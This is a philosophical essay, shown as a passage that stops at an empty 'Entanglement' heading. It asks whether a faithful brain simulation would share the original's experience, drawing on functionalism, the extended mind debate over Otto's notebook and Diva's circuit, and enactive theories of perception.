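# Would a Faithful Brain Simulation Have the Same Experience as the Brain It Copies?

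## The question, the terms and the argument

A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces the activity of a brain step by step. Neuroscientists build such models to find out how brains work. Philosophers ask whether a good enough simulation would have experiences, and whether they would be the same as those of the brain it copies. Many who answer yes assume that an experience ultimately depends only on what happens inside the skull. Other philosophers hold that a mind works partly through its owner's behaviour and surrounding events, so even an exact copy of the brain alone might leave out part of what the experience depends on.

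A woman at dinner reaches for a glass of red wine, lifts it, sips and tastes it. Her eyes guide her hand, her grip tightens as she feels the weight of the glass, and her tongue pushes the wine around her mouth. What would a simulation have to copy for the same taste to occur again? Perhaps it would have to copy only her brain activity during those few seconds. But much of that activity came about because she moved, and she moved in response to what she had just sensed, so perhaps the simulation would also need a hand, a tongue and even the wine.

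### The terms

Experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal character, is what it is like for a subject to be in a state. In the episode, the woman's experience is the sourness and warmth of the sip as she tastes them, not the chemistry of the wine or anything she might say about it.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever material fills that role. In an admittedly simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. A Martian with a silicon interior would be in pain if it had a state in that role. The injury and the wincing both lie outside the brain. A functionalist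 can accept a wide functional role like this, which extends through body, behaviour and surroundings, or can use a narrow one, which begins with the nerve signals entering the brain and ends with those leaving it.

Experience supervenes on the brain if any difference in experience requires a difference in the brain. In that case, if one diner finds the wine sour and another finds it sweet, their brains must differ.

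The vehicle of a mental state is the physical process that carries it, and the content is what the state is about. A pattern of firing in the woman's brain may be the vehicle of her belief that the glass is half full. The glass is part of the content of that belief, but it is not in her head. Even if things outside the brain help determine a state's content, it does not follow that they are part of its vehicle or that they affect how the state feels.

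Lastly, an experience depends causally on what brings it about and constitutively on what it consists of. Pulling the cork was a cause of the taste of the wine but was not part of it. The movements of hand and tongue may also be only causes, or they may be part of the taste. Thompson and Cosmelli (2012), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, describe two opposing views. On the brainbound view, the brain's activity alone is enough to fix experience, and body and world act only as causes. On the enactive view, experience is an activity of a whole organism dealing with its surroundings. The philosopher Ned Block, whom they quote for the brainbound side, looks for the smallest condition that suffices for an experience and holds that nothing outside the brain is part of that condition.

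### The claim under attack

Euan McLean's *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* precisely states the opposing claim, which McLean rejects. He calls it "theoretical" computational functionalism, the view that a computer simulation of a human brain, with the physics perfect down to the atomic level, "would cause the same conscious experience as that brain".

Computational functionalism is stronger than functionalism because it adds that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* that a functionalist need not accept this addition. A functionalist may say that a state is pain only if it tends to produce actual screaming, protest or avoidance, whatever the system computes, just as a substance is a poison only if it tends to sicken somebody.

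In *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, McLean also describes a "practical" version of the claim, about a coarser simulation that runs in real time on a computer small enough to fit on the Earth. That version leaves open whether the simulation has enough detail, for instance whether it must model every neurotransmitter molecule or only the firing of neurons. The theoretical version includes every atom. Nobody could run such a simulation (McLean estimates that a single time step would take more operations than the observable universe has atoms), but the theoretical version is the better target for a philosophical argument, because anything missing from a simulation with every atom in place must lie either outside the brain or in the difference between computing a process and undergoing it.

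McLean's objection is of the latter sort. He argues that what a system computes depends on how an observer maps it, whereas there is a plain fact about whether it has an experience. But he agrees with his opponents about the brain's boundary. In *Is the mind a program?* he assumes that the physics of a person's brain encodes every detail of that person's experience, and he presents this as what materialism about consciousness means. The assumption goes further than materialism, because one can hold that experience is wholly physical and still think that some of the relevant physics is in the hand, the tongue or the glass.

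His definition of a simulation in the same essay shows why the boundary matters. A program simulates a physical process if, given a description of the starting state, it yields the right description of the end state. This definition works for a system that receives no outside input. But a brain constantly receives signals from the eyes, mouth, skin and gut, so its state before the reach does not by itself determine its state after the sip. Something has to supply those signals, and the phrase "a simulation of a human brain" does not specify what that is.

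### Four set-ups

There are four main options, and they preserve different parts of the episode with the wine.

| Set-up | Source of the input | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-only simulation | None | The brain's wiring, and the activity it generates by itself | All signals from body and world, and so the course that the woman's brain activity took during the sip |
| Replayed-input simulation | A recording of the signals that reached the original brain | That course of brain activity, provided the starting state and any chance events also match | Any effect of the brain's outputs on what it receives next |
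| Closed-loop simulation with a simulated body and world | A program that models the arm, mouth, glass and wine | The effect of outputs on later inputs | Real movement and real wine |
| Closed-loop simulation with a robot body | Sensors on a machine in a real room | The effect of outputs on later inputs, and contact with real things | The living body, and the exact signals its nerves sent |

In each case the simulated brain has to do more than produce the right outputs. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Philosophers usually call this "simulation" too. Zanichelli and colleagues also discuss placing models in simulated or robotic environments to test whether they behave like the animal, but do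 not address consciousness.

The brain-only simulation is a poor test because, without signals from the tongue, the simulated brain would soon behave differently from the woman's brain. Even a firm believer in the brainbound view could then agree that it lacks her experience. The replayed-input simulation is the harder case because it keeps everything in the brain the same but removes the brain's interaction with its surroundings. When the simulated brain sends a command to lift the glass, it receives signals from a lifting arm, but it would have received them whatever command it had sent.

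A replayed-input simulation is more than a recording of a brain because it responds when something disturbs it, although its sensory input does not change in response to what it does. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a device they call a trace player, which stores the outputs a system gave on one occasion and displays them in order. They argue that a trace player fails to realise the system's organisation because it does not match what the system would have done under other conditions.

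A toy system from the same paper helps to make this exact. It has two internal switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, and it receives an input u. At each step the switches change according to the rules

x(t+1) = y(t)  and  y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t),

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and otherwise 0. The output is x. Kanai and Ma do not say where the input comes from, but it is easy to supply a very small world: one that sends back 1 whenever the output is 0, and 0 whenever the output is 1. Starting from (0, 0), the system then passes through (0, 1) and settles at (1, 1), having received the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. A second copy, fed that list as a recording, goes through exactly the same states. Now suppose that, once both have settled, a fault turns y to 0 in each. The copy in the closed loop is back at (1, 1) two steps later, since the world reacts to its altered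 output. The copy on the recording alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) for ever.

Until the fault occurs, the two copies follow the same rules and pass through the same states, so no one could tell them apart by inspecting the switches. They differ in what would happen to each copy and its surroundings if something went differently. Much of the dispute is over whether that kind of difference can matter to experience.

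With real brains, the difference would soon show. Thompson and Cosmelli stress that identical inputs do not guarantee identical brain states, because the brain is nonlinear and extremely sensitive to its starting condition, and because most of its inputs arise from its own activity. They think a perfect match is probably impossible in a world with random noise. A thought experiment can stipulate that the chance events match too, but a replayed-input simulation actually built would probably soon be receiving the consequences of movements it had never commanded.

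Functionalists disagree about the two closed-loop set-ups. If only the computation matters, a simulated mouth and simulated wine may do as well as a robot and a real glass of wine. But Schwitzgebel describes a kind of functionalist who requires concrete effects. Such a functionalist can insist on the robot, arguing that a computer model of an oven can't cook a turkey.

### The argument in four steps

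The case against the claim that McLean formulated runs as follows.

1. The functional organisation of whatever realises an experience fixes that experience.
2. That organisation includes behaviour and events outside the brain.
3. A simulation of the brain alone leaves these out.
4. So a simulation of the brain alone may lack the original experience.

Step 1 is the functionalist's premise. Kanai and Ma prove a conditional of the same form: if a conscious property depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, then any other system with the same organisation has the same property. The proof is very short, as they acknowledge, because all the difficulty lies in deciding what "the same organisation" covers. They require the second system to include every variable of brain, body or environment that belongs to the first system's organisation. Someone who accepts step 2 can therefore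 accept their theorem too, and will conclude that the simulation needs a body and a world.

Step 4 needs the word "may" because step 1 implies only that the same organisation brings the same experience. Two different organisations might still produce the same taste, just as 2 + 2 and 3 + 1 both make 4. To replace "may lack" with "lacks", one has to show that the missing part affects how the episode feels.

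Opponents can object to any of the four steps. Philosophers who think the material matters as well as the role it plays deny step 1, though they may have other reasons to distrust brain simulations. Functionalists who keep to narrow roles deny step 2, because they count the woman's hand and the wine, like the cork, as causes of the experience. Opponents of step 3 can say that a state's functional role is what the state would cause if it had its usual connections, and that a disconnected brain keeps those tendencies. Someone who accepts the first three steps may still reject step 4 by holding that what the simulation loses makes no difference to how anything feels. A functionalist can also accept the whole argument about brains on their own and respond by adding the missing body and world, as the closed-loop set-ups do.

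### Three possible conclusions

If the argument succeeds against, say, the replayed-input simulation, it could still support any of three verdicts. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish them.

The most severe verdict is that the simulation has no experience at all. Thompson and Cosmelli reach this verdict about a brain without a body. They say that going through the right internal states would no more give such a brain experiences than it would make a stomach on its own digest. They are concerned more with what makes a creature conscious at all than with what makes one taste differ from another, and they trace consciousness to the way a living body regulates itself. Such self-regulation is much more than steps 1 to 4 supply. Their view would not count against every artificial body, since they require a self-sustaining system that controls its own interactions with the world, but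 not one made of the same materials as us.

The second verdict is that the simulation has an experience, but a different one. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, in a 2001 passage that Gamez quotes, wrote that "Exactly the same neural state can underlie different experiences", just as one position of the body can belong to different dances. In 2004 Noë made a milder bet, that some experiences, or some features of them, may have a purely neural basis but that full-blown, mature human experience does not. Nobody knows how large the difference would be, but any difference would refute theoretical computational functionalism. McLean notes that one could fall back on the claim that a simulation has a similar experience, or at least some experience, but that the program would then no longer fully specify the experience.

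The third verdict is that the simulation feels just as the woman felt but lacks her contact with the world. Block accepts something close to this. He thinks that a brain that came together by chance in the right state would have an experience with the same phenomenal content as an ordinary brain's, but not the same representational content. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, report a related view about a brain kept alive in a vat and stimulated by a computer. Some philosophers hold that its beliefs are really about its artificial environment, or that it has no real beliefs, so its mental life differs from that of an ordinary brain even though the two are subjectively indistinguishable. Similarly, the simulation of the dinner would have the experience of tasting wine without actually tasting any.

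This last verdict does not conflict with McLean's formulation, which concerns only experience. An argument about what a simulated brain's states refer to therefore needs a further premise to show that its experience would differ. Enactive philosophers supply one by holding that perceiving is a relation to the world rather than an inner state caused by it. If they are right, losing contact with the world means losing part of the experience, and the third verdict reduces to one of the other two.

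## Whether a mental state's function reaches outside the brain

According to step 2 of the argument, the functional organisation of a mental state includes behaviour and events outside the brain. Beliefs and calculations are better test cases for this claim than the taste of wine, because philosophers disagree less about what a belief does than about what a taste does.

Functionalism doesn't settle whether a mental state's role reaches outside the brain, since it allows both wide and narrow roles. A defender of step 2 has to show that a narrow role leaves out something important.

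### Harman's wide functionalism

Gilbert Harman (1999), in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*, argues that a description of the brain alone leaves out a mental state's function. He calls a psychological explanation wide if it appeals to a creature's actual or possible surroundings, and narrow if it appeals only to the creature's internal states. He thinks that psychology contains few narrow explanations, if any. When someone draws a picture, for example, each stroke depends on how the last one came out, so an explanation of the next stroke has to include the marks on the paper and the person's perception of them.

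Harman's main example is a device with three possible inputs, A, B and C. Input A leads to output X, input C leads to output Y, and B has no effect. This is a complete narrow account, but nobody could work out from it what the device is for. The device is an air conditioner with a thermostat. A normally results from a temperature above 72 degrees Fahrenheit, B from one between 68 and 72, and C from one below 68, while X turns the cooling on and Y turns it off. The same three rules would fit a pump that keeps a cellar dry, with high water as A and low water as C. Harman accepts that a narrow account can always be given, but he denies that it is enough for understanding how the system functions.

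He also makes the stronger claim that a narrow account cannot identify which parts have a function. Some currents in a radio receiver carry the broadcast, some are harmless leaks, and a few may be short circuits, but an engineer can sort them only by knowing that the receiver's purpose is to turn broadcasts into sound. Similarly, a hallucination is a malfunction, but Harman thinks that nothing inside the head, considered alone, makes it one. He concludes that narrow functionalism is not really functionalism.

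This last step depends on what "function" means. For Harman, a function is something like a job, which a part can do well or badly. Many functionalists mean only a pattern of causes and effects, and in that sense a leak has a role just as the signal does. An atom-by-atom simulation of the receiver would copy the leaks too, even if no one could identify them.

Harman sees the wide view as the older one. Behaviourists, from whom functionalists took much of their approach, usually described both stimulus and response as events in the environment. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1969 that an animal has thoughts about food only if perceiving food can, under certain conditions, lead it to eat. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam took a narrow view, comparing minds to computing machines with sensory inputs and motor outputs. He soon gave it up, having come to reject its assumption that no psychological state presupposes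 the existence of anything except its subject. He cited three centuries of failure in psychology as evidence against that assumption. Jerry Fodor, who accepted the assumption, took the remark to cover everyone from Locke to Chomsky and replied that he would be glad to have done as well as they did.

Harman says we understand how a brain in a vat functions by picturing it as part of a person in a suitable environment, and he does not take the wide view to imply that the states of a brain without a body lack functions. He compares this to testing a car in a laboratory, where it takes nobody anywhere. Mechanics understand the test only because they know what cars do on roads.

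This helps the case against simulation less than it may seem to. A car on a test bench still has brakes, even with no road under it. If a simulated brain is like the car, its states may keep their functions because of what they would do in the right surroundings, as opponents of step 3 maintain. Harman gives good reasons to think that we cannot describe a mental state's function without mentioning the world, but these are not reasons to think that the world has to be present while the state occurs.

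### Long-arm and short-arm roles

Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, names the two options Harman describes while discussing the theory that a thought gets its meaning from its role in perceiving, thinking and deciding. A "short-arm" role stops at the skin, in the sense organs and the organs of movement, while a "long-arm" role extends to things in the world. A short-arm role extends slightly further than a narrow role, so it includes the woman's tongue and her grip but not her glass.

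Philosophers usually compare the two kinds of role using a thought experiment that Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical make-up, abbreviated XYZ. Harman imagines a man called Albert who has a duplicate there. Albert believes that water is wet. His duplicate has a belief that works the same way internally and would produce the same responses to the same sensory input, but it is about XYZ, not water.

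On one theory, meaning has two factors, a short-arm role that Albert and his duplicate share and a separate link to whatever liquid is around them. Harman prefers a single long-arm role that includes the link. Block reports having argued in 1987 that the two theories do not differ in substance. If he is right, the choice between them matters less for a simulation than it first appears, because on both theories a belief about water depends on a connection with water and the duplicates share something that a copy of the brain might preserve.

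Some philosophers infer from the example that only the shared part explains what Albert does, since his duplicate does the same. Harman replies with a case in which Charles pushes Bob out of a boat and Bob drowns. Charles can't defend himself by saying that Bob would have drowned whoever had pushed him, because Charles's push still caused the drowning. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that wide explanations are false or explain nothing, but it doesn't rule out the narrow explanation.

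It also leaves open where the belief itself is. In *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Jack Wadham distinguishes specifying a role by mentioning things beyond the skin, as long-arm functionalists do, from claiming that whatever fills the role is itself partly beyond the skin. The brakes in Harman's car are for stopping it on a road, but the road is not part of the brakes. If beliefs are like brakes, a perfect copy of the brain would contain everything that fills the role of the woman's belief about her glass, and would be missing only the glass. Showing that it was missing part of what fills the role would take a different kind of argument.

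### Calculating with pen and paper

In *Wide Computationalism*, Robert Wilson (1994) offers such an argument for processes that are computations. He argues that the system that carries out a computation need not have the same boundary as the person, so a person's computational states need not depend only on that person's intrinsic physical condition. Several philosophers had assumed that they do. From this and the premise that psychologists classify mental states by the computations they belong to, they concluded that psychologists classify mental states without regard to anything outside the person.

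Wilson's example is multiplication on paper. To multiply 47 by 36, most people write down 282 (47 × 6), write 1,410 (47 × 30) underneath, and add the two to get 1,692. While they work out the second figure, they don't need to keep the first in their heads, because it is on the paper. Wilson suggests that in longer pieces of reasoning, such as a proof in logic, the head may hold only pointers to symbols on the page. Storing the symbols is a step in the process that takes place outside the head. He says that, considered as multipliers, we are parts of wide computational systems.

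Frances Egan argued that the nature of computation rules this out. Computations are formal operations on symbols, and symbols are classes of physical features, so two people who are identical molecule for molecule must carry out the same computations. Wilson answers that this follows only if the computing system is the same thing as the person, which is the point in dispute. Two identical people with different figures on their paper could belong to different systems. Egan's later paper *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* takes a more conciliatory view, that psychologists may describe what they want to explain in wide terms and still explain it by narrow states. On that view, "multiplying on paper" could correctly describe what somebody is doing, even though the states that explain it are all internal.

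Gabriel Segal's objection is harder to dismiss. He seems to allow that wide computation is possible, but thinks that people and their surroundings do not in fact form integrated computational systems. A sheet of paper, for example, only stores the figures until someone reads them. But much the same is true of a memory chip, and we still include memory when we describe what a computer computes. Segal and Wilson both recognise that how much integration a system needs is partly a question for psychologists to investigate.

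Wilson's view poses a difficulty for the claim about simulation that McLean formulated, because it lets someone hold that a mind is nothing but a computation and still deny that the brain carries out all of it.

### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar case for beliefs in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes new facts in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and sets off too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and that the notebook entry is part of his belief.

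Clark and Chalmers's other example is the video game Tetris, in which shapes fall down a screen and the player must fit them together. To see whether a shape will fit, a player can imagine rotating it or press a button and watch it rotate on the screen. Clark and Chalmers hold that the rotation on the screen can be part of the player's thinking, as the imagined rotation is.

The parity principle links the two examples. According to this principle, if part of the world works in a way that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, then it is part of a cognitive process. Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, explains that the principle depends on functionalism because it assumes that the same mental state can have different physical realisers. Functionalists had long accepted that these realisers can differ in material, and some accepted that they can differ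 in location too. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, pointed out that a machine whose scattered parts communicate by radio could be in the same functional state as one in a single box. Wheeler adds only that the inputs and outputs that define a mental state are those of the whole system, whose boundaries need not be those of the human body.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that the extended mind thesis commits a "coupling-constitution fallacy". They say an object is not part of a process just because the process interacts closely with it. This principle is sound, and Wheeler agrees that causal dependence is never enough to make an object part of a process, even when a brain like ours could not have done the task without the object. No matter how closely Otto interacts with his notebook, he could be using it as a cook uses a recipe, without it being part of his mind.

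In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers replies that the charge rests on a misreading of the argument for the thesis. He and Clark use the parity principle to infer that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because it does for him what memory does for Inga. They don't infer this from the fact that Otto interacts with it. This answers the charge in Otto's case, but the argument then depends on whether the notebook and Inga's memory really do the same thing.

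Robert Rupert thinks that notebooks do not function as human memory does. People learn pairs of items better when they make up their own connection between the two, which psychologists call the generation effect. A notebook in which somebody else had written the connections would not show the effect, and Rupert argues that a notebook that did show it would do so only by accident. Wheeler responds that such details of human memory are the wrong standard. He says we should first define what makes a process cognitive, without mentioning where it happens, and then see which things qualify. But the definition can be detailed enough to exclude the notebook or general enough to include it. Mark Rowlands, whose objection Wheeler discusses, thought the two sides were deadlocked because both argue in functionalist terms.

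Adams and Aizawa also argue from biology. They expect processes as distinctive as cognition to depend on equally distinctive lower-level processes, and they think that in actual human beings only neurons provide these. Wheeler counters that vertebrates and fruit flies both have an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, but the two enzymes have unrelated structures and use different chemical reactions. This disproves the general principle, although it is no evidence that notebooks can do what neurons do.

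### Diva, and the limits of perception and action

Clark later imagined a woman called Diva who can no longer do simple division after minor brain damage. Doctors restore the ability with a silicon circuit outside her head that exchanges signals with the rest of her brain. Clark thought that anyone who accepted the circuit as part of her thinking had accepted his main point.

Katalin Farkas objected that this made the point too easy. Adams, Aizawa and Rupert, who have opposed the extended mind thesis for years, are all happy to accept Diva's circuit. Chalmers was persuaded and restated the thesis. On the new version, outside things can be parts of a person's mental states in virtue of the person's interacting with them through perception and action. Otto reads and writes, and the Tetris player watches and presses, so both cases still count. Diva's does not, because she neither sees her circuit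 nor does anything to it. Chalmers considered tying the thesis to existing technology instead but did not want its truth to depend on the date. (He mentions Block's joke that the thesis was false in 1995 and has since become true because of smartphones.)

Diva's case still matters to brain simulation, because a scan that stopped at her skull would miss the circuit and produce a copy that couldn't do division. Even the firmest opponents of the extended mind would agree that the copy lacked something mental, so being inside the head is not what makes the brain special. A careful simulator would copy the circuit as well.

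The restatement also shows what Chalmers regards as the best objection to his own thesis, which is that the mind may be whatever goes on between perception and action. Otto has to look at his notebook, so on this view it cannot be part of his mind. Chalmers does not think this is decisive. He would give up perception and action as the mind's boundaries, because Otto's notebook entry explains his walk to 53rd Street much as Inga's memory explains hers. Yet an opponent can accept that explanation and say that Otto at first believed only that the address was in the notebook, and came to believe that the museum was on 53rd Street when he read it.

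If the objection succeeds, it excludes notebooks from the mind and also limits the mind to what lies between perception and action. That is roughly the boundary of a narrow functional role, and a simulation run on replayed inputs preserves everything within it.

### How far the mind would spread

If Chalmers is instead right to give up the boundary, we need another way to stop the mind from spreading to every book a person might consult. Clark sets conditions on Otto's notebook that exclude most books. The notebook must be reliably available and typically used, Otto must accept what it contains more or less automatically, and he must be able to get at the contents easily when he needs them.

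Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that Clark cannot rely on the conditions, and Wadham explains why. Clark works from common-sense functionalism, which defines each mental state's role by everyday assumptions about the mind. When a critic points out a difference between Otto and Inga, Clark imagines a Martian who differs from us only in that respect. People, for instance, tend to remember the last items on a list best, but we would not say that a Martian without this quirk had no memory. So the quirk cannot be essential to memory, and Otto does not need it.

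Sprevak uses the Martians to argue against Clark. A Martian might seldom use its memories, have trouble retrieving them, or quickly check each one before accepting it, and surely it would still have beliefs. But then none of Clark's conditions is essential to having beliefs, and nothing prevents us from crediting people with beliefs stored in any book they happen to read. Sprevak thinks this is absurd and blames functionalism. His argument would not help anyone using functionalism against brain simulations, because it reaches step 2 of their argument in a way that would refute step 1, which is functionalism itself.

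Wadham finds the same mistake in both men, and illustrates it with someone who insists that a drumstick is a pen. If you object that it can't write, he replies that neither can a pen that has run out of ink. If you object that it doesn't look like a pen, he replies that a pen could be made to look like anything. No single feature is essential to a pen, but the drumstick lacks too many of the usual ones at once to be one. Frank Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell, on whose functionalism Clark relies, use pens to make the same point about mental states. Otto's supposed belief may differ from an ordinary one in many respects at once. For example, we could cut him off from it by blinding him.

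Clark could reply that he meant his conditions to count only in combination. That would answer Sprevak, but critics could then combine their objections to Otto in the same way, and Clark could no longer answer them with the Martians, who each differ from us in only one respect. Wadham concludes that common-sense functionalism implies neither that Otto's mind extends nor that everybody's does. This seems right, and it leaves the burden of proof on Clark. Chalmers would limit how far minds extend by requiring that the person endorse the information on retrieving it, and perhaps that the person had endorsed it before. He would accept whatever surprising cases remained.

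### What a simulated brain could believe and work out

Suppose someone scans the woman's brain while she believes her glass is half full and runs the copy as a brain-only simulation. On a short-arm account, the copy keeps the part of the belief that she would share with a duplicate, at least until the lack of input changes its activity. On Harman's view, what the copy believes depends on which surroundings we picture it in. If we picture it at the dinner, its state is still a belief about a glass of wine, but if its surroundings are only those of the computer it runs on, there may be nothing for the belief to be about. Since Harman allows for possible surroundings as well as actual ones, his view alone does not imply that the copy has lost her beliefs.

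A simulation of Inga's brain would contain the museum's address, but a simulation of Otto's would not, unless he was reading it when he was scanned. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the simulation therefore lacks one of Otto's beliefs, though their critics would say it lacks only his notebook. Both sides would expect the simulated Otto to try to reach for the missing notebook. Similarly, a simulated brain could start multiplying 47 by 36, but it would have no paper on which to write down the first partial product, 282, while it worked out the rest. On Wilson's account, it would be running only the part of the computation that happens in the brain.

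A closed-loop simulation could make up for these losses. If a program stored the 282 on simulated paper and displayed it whenever the simulated brain looked, it would restore the missing step, because a step in a computation is the same whatever stores the symbols. A recording of the original page would not work as well, because it would still show 282 even if the simulated brain made a mistake and wrote 292.

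None of this yet implies anything about experience. Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even when she is asleep, when the belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Otto's notebook stands in for a belief of this kind, so the argument about his beliefs can be right without implying anything about how he feels. Clark and Chalmers allowed from the start that experience might depend only on what is inside the organism, and Chalmers reports that no proposed example of extended consciousness has won much support. An example like Diva's is easy to construct by moving the circuit behind an experience outside the skull, but that would change only the circuit's location, not its role. Twin Earth doesn't help either, because Albert and his duplicate have beliefs about different liquids, but nothing in the case suggests that the liquids taste different to them. Step 4 needs a case in which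 what happens outside the brain makes a difference to how something feels. The philosophers who claim to have one mostly start from perception, which they regard as something a whole animal does.

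## Whether perceiving is an activity of brain, body and world

Enactive philosophers think that the woman tastes the wine by rolling it around her mouth and sensing how it changes as she does so, and that this activity is the experience. They reject the description most people would give, in which the wine touches her tongue, signals travel to her brain, and the taste occurs as the last step. If they are right, a simulation of her brain alone would lack part of the taste itself, not only part of a belief or a calculation.

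### Perceiving as a skill

Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, compares perceiving to the way a blind person gets to know a cluttered room by tapping around it, gradually, through probing and movement, and never all at once. Noë concludes that perceiving is a way of acting. Pace (2005), in *Action in Perception*, a review of Noë's book of the same name, contrasts this view with traditional theories, which treat perception as an input to action but not as a kind of action.

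Noë had worked out the idea for vision with Kevin O'Regan in 2001. Their central notion is the sensorimotor contingency, which Wheeler (2015), in *Extended Consciousness*, explains as the law-like effect that a movement by the perceiver or an object has on what the perceiver senses. A wine glass spans about twice the angle in the woman's view from half a metre away as it does from a metre, so it looms as she leans towards it, and it disappears when she shuts her eyes. A voice grows louder as she leans in, but shutting her eyes has no effect on it. On this theory, seeing feels different from hearing because it follows different laws of this kind, and a perceiver sees by using an implicit, practical grasp of them.

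Clark (2009) observes in *Spreading the Joy?* that Noë's account explains perception mainly by the know-how behind an activity, not by the activity itself. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the account against brain simulations, because the brain might store all of the know-how, and a simulation would then copy it.

The other leading enactive philosophers, Susan Hurley and Evan Thompson, emphasize other points. Hurley stressed the loops of cause and effect that run from the brain through the body and the world and back. Thompson's *Sensorimotor Subjectivity* (2012) links the sensorimotor account to a theory of selfhood and to people's awareness of their own bodies.

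In *Sorting Out the Neural Basis of Consciousness*, Noë and Thompson (2004) give a reason to doubt that any group of neurons could match an experience by itself. When you look at a table, you see it from where you are, and you know implicitly that it would have looked different if you had moved. A belief about the table doesn't depend on your position in this way. They find it hard to see how anything less than a whole perceiver could have an experience with this feature. They say that neural activity is surely necessary for experience and may not be sufficient, but they don't infer that experience must extend beyond the head. They say only evidence can show whether its physical basis does.

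Clark thinks that Otto's notebook can be part of Otto's mind, but he denies that anyone has shown that the processes that carry experience (its "vehicles") also extend beyond the brain. A toothache seems to be in the tooth, but the process that carries it may still be in the brain. Clark examines three arguments meant to show that some of these processes extend beyond the brain.

### The same experience from different neural activity

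Blind people can learn to perceive distant objects with a camera that turns images into vibrations on the skin, provided they control the camera themselves, and some report that the experience comes to seem like sight. Hurley and Noë (2003) supposed that after training, this experience depends on partly different brain areas from ordinary sight. The two would then have little in common inside the head, but they share a pattern of movement and sensation. In both, for instance, things loom as the perceiver approaches them. Noë inferred that this pattern gives the experience its visual quality, and that "Experience is realized in the active life of the skillful animal".

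Clark replies that the evidence concerns training. Moving the camera may be necessary to adjust the neurons, but once they have adjusted, their activity may be enough for the experience. Block had made the same point in 2005.

Hurley and Noë could avoid this problem by leaving open which system is sufficient for the experience and asking instead why a given neural state goes with seeing rather than with touching or hearing. A list of active brain areas doesn't answer that question. But Hurley and Noë wrote that when someone describes how visual sensations change with movement, "we have an 'aha' reaction", because we understand why perceiving in that way is like seeing.

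Clark thinks this version gives up the original conclusion. Many philosophers who think the vehicles of experience are all neural already classify neural states by what they are about, and so by their relation to things outside. They too can say why two different patterns of firing both count as visual. They can also explain why a person with one of those patterns ducks when a ball approaches and says that it looms, an explanation Clark thinks deserves "at least a mild 'aha'". Neither side explains why seeing has its particular quality, as Hurley and Noë admitted.

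The retreat from a claim about sufficiency to one about explanation matters a great deal for simulation. Thompson and Cosmelli accept, following Hurley, that experience could supervene on the brain even if nobody could explain it without mentioning the body. Someone who built a perfect copy of the brain's activity would then not need that explanation. If functionalism is true and the brain's organisation alone fixes how something tastes, the copy will have the same experience of taste, even if explaining that experience requires studying the tongue.

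### Detail that is there when you look

Human eyes pick up fine detail, and most colour, only in a small central region called the fovea. Yet the world doesn't look like a sharp, coloured patch surrounded by a grey blur. Dennett imagined a room whose wallpaper repeats the same portrait of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor would report seeing a wall of identical Marilyns, although the visitor could look directly at only one or two at a time.

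Dennett and others conclude that visitors are wrong about how much they experience, but Noë thinks the visitors are right. On his account, they experience the whole wall as detailed because they can bring any part of it into focus with a flick of the eyes, and they implicitly know this. He compares the unseen detail to a file on a remote server, which is present on your desktop because you can open it whenever you like. If he is right, the experience depends on the wall and on the visitors' ability to look around it, as well as on their brains.

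Clark thinks the comparison doesn't help Noë, because a file you could open is only potentially on your screen, and the dispute is about what carries an actual experience. Noë saw this difficulty and answered that experience is "virtual all the way in". Even the part of a coloured shirt you are looking at directly has further details you could attend to, so no part of the experience is simply present while the rest is only available. Clark isn't sure what this means. If Noë means that one can always notice more, it doesn't follow that anything outside the brain carries the experience. If he means that an experience takes time, a process entirely within the brain can take time too.

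Dave Ward replied to Clark in 2012 by arguing from the nature of experience. If an experience is a relationship between a perceiver and her surroundings, then facts about what is inside her cannot settle whether she has it, just as facts about one person alone cannot settle whether he is married. Ward concluded that the machinery of experience must include more than what is inside the perceiver.

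Wheeler asks what this relationship requires. If it requires actual movement, somebody who kept her eyes still in front of the wallpaper wouldn't experience it, which is hard to believe and conflicts with Noë's claim that being able to look is enough. If it requires only that she be ready to look around skilfully, her brain could contain that readiness. Wheeler doesn't think relations are a problem in themselves. Some enactive philosophers say that a relation has no location, but he points out that towing, which is a relation between two cars and a rope, takes place on a particular stretch of road.

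The two options differ in the case of a simulation that runs on replayed input. Suppose the signals that reached the woman's brain in the Marilyn room were recorded and then fed to a simulation of her brain. The simulation would be as ready to look left as she was, and the detail would arrive when expected as long as it commanded the same eye movements. But if it commanded a different glance, the recording would still supply the portraits she had looked at. The simulation would share her sense that the whole wall was available, but for the simulation that sense would be false. An enactive philosopher who says that the wall looks different to the simulation has to hold that access affects how things look even while nobody is using it. Neither Noë nor Ward gives an independent reason to believe this.

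### Entanglement

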